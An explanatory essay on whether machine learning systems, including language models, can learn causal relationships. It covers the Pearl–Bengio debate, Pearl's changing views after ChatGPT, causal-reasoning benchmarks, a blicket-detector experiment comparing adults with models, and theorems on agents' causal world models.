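Sometimes a change in the world acts as an intervention that the learner did not have to make. Such changes carry causal information, which Schölkopf (2019), in *Causality for Machine Learning*, argues that machine learning had been discarding. Animals make heavy use of their own interventions, of shifts from one environment to another and of the order of events in time, while researchers "consider these factors a nuisance" and try to remove them. For example, one common reinforcement learning technique stores the program's experiences and shuffles them before training on them.

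Schölkopf, a machine learning researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, illustrates the problem with an online shop that suggests a laptop to a customer looking for a laptop rucksack. The two purchases go together, and knowing about either one reduces our uncertainty about the other by the same amount. But people buy the rucksack because they own a laptop. A recommendation is an intervention, and the shop cannot work out from this symmetrical statistic which product to recommend to buyers of the other.

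He agrees with Pearl about the basic limit. European countries with more storks reportedly have higher birth rates. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might influence both. Without further assumptions, observational data on the two quantities cannot separate these explanations. Timing can help, but it is not enough alone, since a barometer falls before a storm without causing it.

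In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) tested whether a learner can use changes in the data to work out which variable causes which. They generated artificial data in which a variable A caused a variable B, each with ten possible values, and trained two models on a large sample. One model learned the probabilities of A and then of B given A, while the other learned the probabilities of B and then of A given B. The two performed equally well on new data from the same source, as the theory predicts.

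Then the researchers randomly changed the probabilities of A, left the mechanism from A to B unchanged, and gave both models a few examples from the new distribution. The model with the correct causal direction adapted faster. The gap was widest within the first 10 to 20 examples and disappeared after enough data. They repeated this 10,000 times, making 100 changes to each of 100 starting distributions.

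The reason is a matter of counting. The model with the right direction has to relearn only the probabilities of A, which are 9 free numbers, since the tenth follows from the rest. In the other model, both the probabilities of B and the table of A given B are now wrong, which makes 99. Bengio and colleagues turned this difference into a training signal. Their program starts out undecided between the two directions and shifts its belief towards the one that adapts faster, without being told what changed. (Measuring how fast a model adapts takes a lot of time, so *Efficiently Disentangle Causal Representations* (2022) proposes comparing the two models' errors on the changed data directly.)

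This puts the idea behind Tian and Pearl's use of spontaneous changes into a form that a neural network can learn from. It is also evidence that a learner can find a causal arrow without being given it. But the researchers supplied two assumptions. The first is that changes are sparse, meaning that only one or a few mechanisms change at a time. The advantage also depends on which mechanism changes. If the mechanism from A to B changes and the probabilities of A don't, the right model has to relearn 90 numbers and the wrong model 99, so the advantage nearly disappears. The second assumption is the list of candidates, which included A → B and B → A but not a hidden common cause.

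### Where do the assumptions come from?

Nobody in this debate claims that passive observations alone are enough to answer causal questions. Bengio co-authored the proof that they are not, and Schölkopf makes the same point with his stork example. Statisticians outside Pearl's tradition agree. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) begin *Causal Inference*, a comparison of three frameworks, by saying that causal inference requires assumptions beyond those needed to analyze associations. The dispute is about where those assumptions come from, and in particular whether a person has to supply them.

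In a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yann LeCun said that the main trouble with causal graphs is acquiring the knowledge to put in them, and that relying on human experts for it is "essentially impractical". Asked about Pearl's worry that neural networks cannot learn what causes what, he called Pearl "right and wrong". He said researchers had not thought much about the problem with classic networks, but many were now working on it. He added that people are also poor judges of causes, giving the example that many small children say moving branches make the wind.

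That is a fair point against trusting experts, and it fits with Imbens's complaint about diagrams that nobody can defend. But it doesn't show that a machine can do without assumptions. The child has seen wind and moving branches together many times and wrongly concluded that the branches cause the wind, which is the same mistake that is easy to make with the copied coins.

In a July 2020 blog post, *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research* (Pearl, 2020), Pearl argued against the view that all knowledge comes from data, whether through our own senses or through culture and genes. He allowed that this may be a valid picture of evolution, but called it a bad strategy for research, for three reasons. Evolution is slow, and in an emergency such as the COVID-19 pandemic people have to act on sparse data with the help of models they already have. A machine must also represent knowledge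 in some form, and some forms, such as tables of conditional probabilities, cannot be used to predict the effects of actions. Finally, the people who use the answers think in terms of cause and effect. He concluded that learning should draw on both data and "man-made models of how data are generated".

Bengio replied by email on 3 August. He accepted this for a scientist who already knows a lot about the structure of a problem. But he argued that babies under three and chimpanzees come to understand causes without formal theories. He also wanted to build robots that learn without human theories, and AI systems that discover concepts humans don't have. Such learners would presumably rely on observations that include the effects of their own or other agents' interventions. "These observations are still data", he wrote, "just of a richer kind". He admitted that ignoring human knowledge may seem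 silly, but said that this knowledge is sometimes wrong or incomplete.

Pearl replied the next morning that Bengio's objection applied only to the first of his three reasons. He argued that causal modelling provides both knowledge about particular subjects and a general "template" for storing it. A baby and a chimp given the same experiences, including the same chances to play with things, will not reach the same understanding, because the baby starts with a richer inborn template. Causal models are a concrete proposal for what that template looks like. He concluded that researchers should study them whether the causal knowledge comes from an expert or is learned from data by a machine.

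Bengio replied that he agreed. He said he would count what Pearl called a template among the inductive biases, the built-in assumptions that make a learning system prefer some explanations to others.

In an addendum to the journal version of the post, *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research* (Pearl, 2021), Pearl described machine learning as a supplement to causal inference and rejected the view that causal reasoning is a special kind of inductive bias within machine learning. He wrote that someone who has never seen a needle probably cannot find one in a haystack, and that most machine learning researchers had never seen a causal model at work. In a January 2023 post, *Causal Inference (CI)* (Pearl, 2023), he said he had answered "in the negative" when asking whether data-fitting methods could ever acquire causal abilities. He objected to attempts to "dismiss" causal inference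 as a kind of inductive bias or a problem of missing data. The ladder, he wrote, shows what information from outside the data such proposals would need to work.

This is partly a dispute over which field contains the other, which matters little, but Pearl has a point about the label. Every learning system has inductive biases, and most of them don't help here. A preference for simple explanations, probably the most common bias, cannot determine which coin copies the other, because the two models are mirror images and equally simple. Any other bias that treats X and Y alike will also fail unless something in the data distinguishes the two models. Calling causal knowledge an inductive bias therefore doesn't specify which bias is needed, which is the hard part.

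In Bengio's experiment, the assumption that few mechanisms change at once, combined with data from a changing world, was enough to find the direction of causation between X and Y. The assumption is not specific to X and Y, so it requires no expert knowledge of the subject. If assumptions this general also prove sufficient outside the laboratory, Pearl will have been right that learners need a template, and Bengio that they can fill it in themselves. Pearl came close to this position in a talk in December 2020, four months after the emails. He called for hybrid systems that supplement data with knowledge of the subject, common sense and culture, and above all with the "innate causal templates" that let toddlers make sense of their toys.

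## Can AI systems trained on data now reason about causes?

Pearl's 2019 argument was about systems that learn from records of events, such as which patients took a drug and which of them recovered. A language model learns from text, and a lot of it is about causes. People write up experiments, explain why a bridge fell, and argue about whether a war would have started if an assassin had missed. So although a language model is trained only to predict the next word, its training text includes answers to questions on all three levels of the ladder.

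A paper reporting that a drug cut deaths in a randomised trial gives second-level information to anyone who reads it, even someone who has never met a patient. A system trained on a million such papers is still fitting data, but the data are results of experiments rather than passive observations.

### Pearl's partial change of mind

Pearl accepted much of this within a year of ChatGPT's release. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, an interview published on 1 September 2023, he told Mackenzie (2023), his co-author on *The Book of Why*, that he had been forced to reconsider his proof that observational studies cannot answer causal questions. He said he had not allowed for training text that itself contains causal information, and that the restrictions of the ladder "do not hold anymore because the data is text".

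He had tried ChatGPT on an example from the book. A captain signals to two riflemen, both fire, and the prisoner dies. Would the prisoner be alive if the first rifleman had held his fire? The answer is no, because the captain must have given the signal, so the second rifleman would have fired anyway. Records of real firing squads would not help a learner if both riflemen always fired together, because no record would show one holding back. ChatGPT first remarked that shooting people is dangerous. After more prompting, it gave what Pearl called an "A+ answer", which included the technical term "overdetermination" for an effect with two sufficient causes.

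He was still not persuaded that ChatGPT had a causal model. He said it had no structure to fit new knowledge into, and that if he gave it a problem about inoculations with the same causal structure, he would have to start prompting from scratch. He offered no test of that prediction in the interview.

In spring 2024 Pearl told the podcaster Alex Molak, in *Free Will, LLMs & Intelligence*, that language models copy the causal models of the people who wrote the text and mix them into a "salad of rumors". He also complained that he had to keep restating assumptions that already followed from the firing squad story. On 16 January 2026 he told Sam Harris, in a conversation transcribed in StationLM's *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026), that more data and computing power would not overcome the limits of language models. For example, he said, they learn about treatments from what doctors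 have written, not from the hospitals' data.

His most recent account comes from the summer of 2026. In Peterman, in *Turing Award Winner*, he says that language models read "assumptions-laden world models" written by people, and so "do not violate the restriction of the ladder". (A video interview shared by Kim (2025), in *Judea Pearl, 2011 ACM Turing Award Recipient*, is older than it looks. Pearl recorded it on 26 July 2022, according to the Computer History Museum's *Pearl, Judea oral history* (2022), four months before ChatGPT came out.)

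The 2026 wording is more accurate than the 2023 one. The causal hierarchy theorem limits which questions can be answered from lower-level data, and text isn't purely lower-level data, so the proof never needed reconsidering. But the 2019 footnote, on its natural reading, implies that a system stays on the first level as long as it only optimises some property of its data, and that claim did fail. Predicting the next word seems to fit that description, yet the firing squad question is on the third level.

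Pearl now proposes a different test. A system would get raw data on patients, smoking and cancer, run some experiments, and try to work as an automated scientist without articles from the internet. He thinks today's language models would fail. The experiments are essential because, as he told Peterman, a language model with only passive records would be "in the same difficulty as you are".

### Reciting or reasoning?

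In 2023, researchers already disagreed about what a correct answer from a language model shows. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues gave models the names of two quantities, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which one influences the other. The best model was right 97% of the time, 13 percentage points better than the best earlier method, which used the quantities' numerical values. On a set of counterfactual questions about everyday situations, the best score was 92%.

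The first result is less surprising than it looks, because the language models didn't use the measurements. Their training text included the fact that it is colder up a mountain. The earlier methods had to find the causal direction from the measurements alone, which is impossible without further assumptions, as the copied coins show.

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argued in *Causal Parrots* that language models pick up correlations among *statements* of causal facts, and recite the facts without being able to derive them. On this view, a model that outputs "altitude affects temperature" is like a student who has memorised the answer.

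A test can avoid memorised answers by removing familiar words. Jin and colleagues' *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023) told models which lettered variables were correlated or independent, then asked whether a causal claim followed. Seventeen models scored close to chance. Further training on such problems helped, but the gains largely vanished when the researchers renamed the variables or rephrased the questions. CLadder, another 2023 benchmark, has about 10,000 short stories with questions from all three levels, and a causal inference engine calculates the correct answers. GPT-4 got about 62% right, or 70% when prompted to go through the formal steps. The models tested are now several generations old, so the design of the tests is more interesting today than the scores.

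Molak described a benchmark of this kind to Pearl, who asked whether the stories used everyday objects or bare letters. Molak said that models did much worse with letters, and that people do too. How much this counts against the models depends on whether the story states every causal link. If it does, the names shouldn't matter, and a lower score with letters suggests that the model was relying on its training text. If it doesn't, the names may be the only clue to the missing links. For example, someone who sees "Z" in the drug table instead of "gender" or "blood pressure" cannot choose the right analysis, however well they reason.

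*The Book of Why* proposed Pearl's "mini-Turing test", in which a machine hears a simple story and must answer causal questions about it as well as a three-year-old could. Tiehen argues in *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test* that a language model could pass without grasping interventions or counterfactuals, and that this counts against the test.

Pearl used to reply to this kind of worry that faking intelligence is so hard that any machine that can fake it must have it. A machine that memorised one set of answers for each possible causal diagram would need 25 sets for three variables, 543 for four, and more than 4 × 10¹⁸ for ten. No machine could store that many, so it must be working the answers out. But he told Peterman that the argument fails for language models because they take their answers from people who have already worked them out.

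That is only convincing for questions somebody has already answered, or very similar ones. If we keep inventing stories with new structures, a language model, like any other system, must eventually run out of borrowed answers. So the useful tests are those whose answers cannot be in the training text.

### A machine nobody has written about

*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) reports one such test, which is also close to the one Pearl asks for because the participants choose their own experiments. The test adapts the "blicket detector", a machine psychologists use to study how children learn about causes. Each participant gets four objects, some of which are "nexioms". Under one rule the machine switches on when *any* nexiom is on it, and under the other only when *all* of them are. The participant puts objects on the machine, sees whether it switches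 on, stops when ready, and then says which objects are nexioms and which rule applies.

There are 16 possible sets of nexioms and two rules, which makes 32 hypotheses. In the language models' trials, two of the four objects were nexioms. Under the "any" rule, testing each object alone is enough, because two of them switch the machine on and only one hypothesis fits that result. Under the "all" rule, the same four tests all fail, which leaves eleven combinations of two or more objects that might be needed together. Samiei and colleagues ran each model 24 times under each rule and compared the results with those of 102 adults who did the same task.

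| | Fully correct, "all" rule | Fully correct, "any" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

GPT-5 did better than the adults under both rules, and clearly better under the harder one, at 92% against 67%. Samiei and colleagues put more weight on even strong models falling short of the "top" humans, whose perfect score was guaranteed because they were picked from the people who got everything right. The number of tests used is a more informative comparison. In successful runs under the "all" rule, the six top adults needed 8.5 tests on average, GPT-5 10.4, and successful adults in general 11.2. None of the six models tested is among the leading ones at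 the end of 2026.

Learners do better when they see the results of the tests they choose. Another 102 adults only watched somebody else's tests, and 102 more proposed tests but saw the results of another person's tests instead. Under the "all" rule, 69% of the people who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who only watched and 12% of those who proposed tests. The study had no matching experiment on the models, so we don't know how much choosing its own tests helped GPT-5.

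GPT-5 could not have learned from any text which objects were nexioms, so it had to learn this from the experiments. This weighs against Pearl's 2023 remark that a language model has nowhere to put new causal knowledge. It also bears on whether people must supply the causal model, since nobody gave GPT-5 one for this machine.

They did supply much of the template, though. The task fixes which four things could be causes, and the final question offers only two rules to choose from. Nothing hidden affects the machine, and it never misfires. An invented word disguises the link to the published blicket experiments, but a model that has read them would probably still see it. Pearl's smoking and cancer data would have none of these simplifications. The result also doesn't bear on his claim about passive data, because GPT-5 was intervening.

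### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Pearl told Mackenzie that reinforcement learning reaches "level one and three-fourths" of the ladder. A program that plays enough chess learns how well its moves work, but in his view it can infer nothing about a move it hasn't tried, or about the result of combining two interventions it has only tried separately. He said it would need a causal model to infer either.

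*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a version of this claim. Richens and Everitt asked whether an agent must learn a causal model to cope with new conditions, or whether some other inductive bias would be enough. Their theorem says that if an agent makes good decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment, then its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct a causal model of that environment.

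A bet on the copied coins shows how the proof works. Suppose an agent bets on whether Y is 0 or 1, without seeing either coin, and we tell it how we are going to interfere. With probability p we will set Y to 0, and otherwise we will set X to 1. Let q be the chance that Y is 1 when we set X to 1, which is what we want to find out. The chance that Y comes up 1 is then

(1 − p) × q

A good agent bets on 1 as long as the probability that Y is 1 is above one half, and on 0 once it is below. We raise p and note when the agent switches. If it switches at p = 1/2, then q must be 1, which means that Y copies X. If it bets on 0 however small we make p, then q is at most 1/2, and a mirror-image test, in which we sometimes set Y to 1, gives the exact value of q. We can therefore infer what the agent knows about causes from its bets alone.

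The theorem also covers imperfect agents. Suppose q is 0.8 and the agent's bet can be worse than the best one by up to 0.1. The agent should switch at p = 0.375, but it may switch anywhere between about 0.31 and 0.44, so our estimate of q lies between 0.73 and 0.89. In general, when the agent's losses from its mistakes are small, the error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to them. Richens and Everitt confirmed the pattern in 1,000 small simulated environments.

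Several assumptions go into this:

- The agent must cope with changes to *every* variable in the environment, including ones it cannot see, and with random mixtures of such changes.
- Someone tells the agent what has changed. (This makes the agent's task easier, so an agent that copes without being told must know at least as much.)
- The agent's decision affects its payoff but not the environment. A bet or a diagnosis qualifies, while most of what a robot does would not. Richens and Everitt expect that they can drop this assumption.
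- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves, and the environment is not one of a few finely balanced exceptions.

The first is very demanding, and no existing system is known to meet it. An agent that handles fewer changes would presumably reveal only part of the model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a similar result for agents that pursue goals over many steps. It also shows that the result does not extend to an agent that maximizes only the immediate payoff, which can behave optimally without learning how its actions change the world.

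This theorem is the strongest support for Pearl's claim that causal models are necessary, but the support is limited. The causal model only has to be recoverable from the agent's behaviour, so the agent needn't contain anything that looks like a diagram. The model also covers only the first two levels of the ladder, so the theorem doesn't show that an adaptable agent can answer counterfactual questions.

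The theorem leaves open how the agent acquired its causal model. Richens and Everitt point out that rewarding an agent for adapting will not produce a causal model if the training data don't identify one. So the theorem is compatible with Pearl's view that fitting passive data isn't enough, but it doesn't support the idea that a person has to provide the model. As evidence that networks can learn such models themselves, Richens and Everitt cite a network trained to predict legal moves in Othello. It had built an internal representation of the board, and when researchers altered that representation, its predictions changed to match, even for positions outside its training data.

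### Networks trained on simulated causes

In 2025 two groups instead trained networks to estimate causal effects directly. A simulator generates a random structural causal model and a table of data from it. Because the simulator has the model's equations, it can also compute what an intervention would do. The network learns to predict the intervention's effect from the table. After training on a very large number of these simulated examples, the network produces an estimate from a real dataset in a single step, without further training and without anyone drawing a diagram.

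This doesn't contradict Pearl, even though the network receives only observations and answers a second-level question, because its answers also depend on the simulator. Suppose that coin Y copies coin X in half of the simulated worlds, and X copies Y in the other half. A table of data doesn't show which kind of world it came from, so the network's best estimate of the probability that Y is 1 when X is set to 1 is 0.75. That is halfway between the right answers, 1 and 0.5, and wrong in both worlds. If Y copies X in every simulated world, the network will answer 1. The data are identical in the two cases, so the difference comes entirely from the simulator.

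So the causal assumptions enter through the choice of worlds to simulate, which differs between the two systems. *CausalPFN* (Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues, 2025) simulates worlds where the measured variables are enough to deal with confounding. An analyst makes the same assumption when using the adjustment formula, and it fails for the clinic's records if the patients' ages are left out. *Do-PFN* (Robertson, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) draws on a wider variety of causal structures, and the user doesn't need to specify which one applies. But as in the coin example, when several structures fit the data, the estimate is a compromise between them, weighted by how often each appeared in the simulator.

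For an analyst, this is still a change from Pearl's inference engine, which needs a new diagram for every problem. Here people write down their assumptions once, as a program that generates simulated worlds, and the network applies them to any table it receives. But these assumptions are harder to inspect than a diagram, where a critic can point to a missing arrow. To dispute one of the network's estimates, a critic has to question whether the real world resembles millions of simulated ones.
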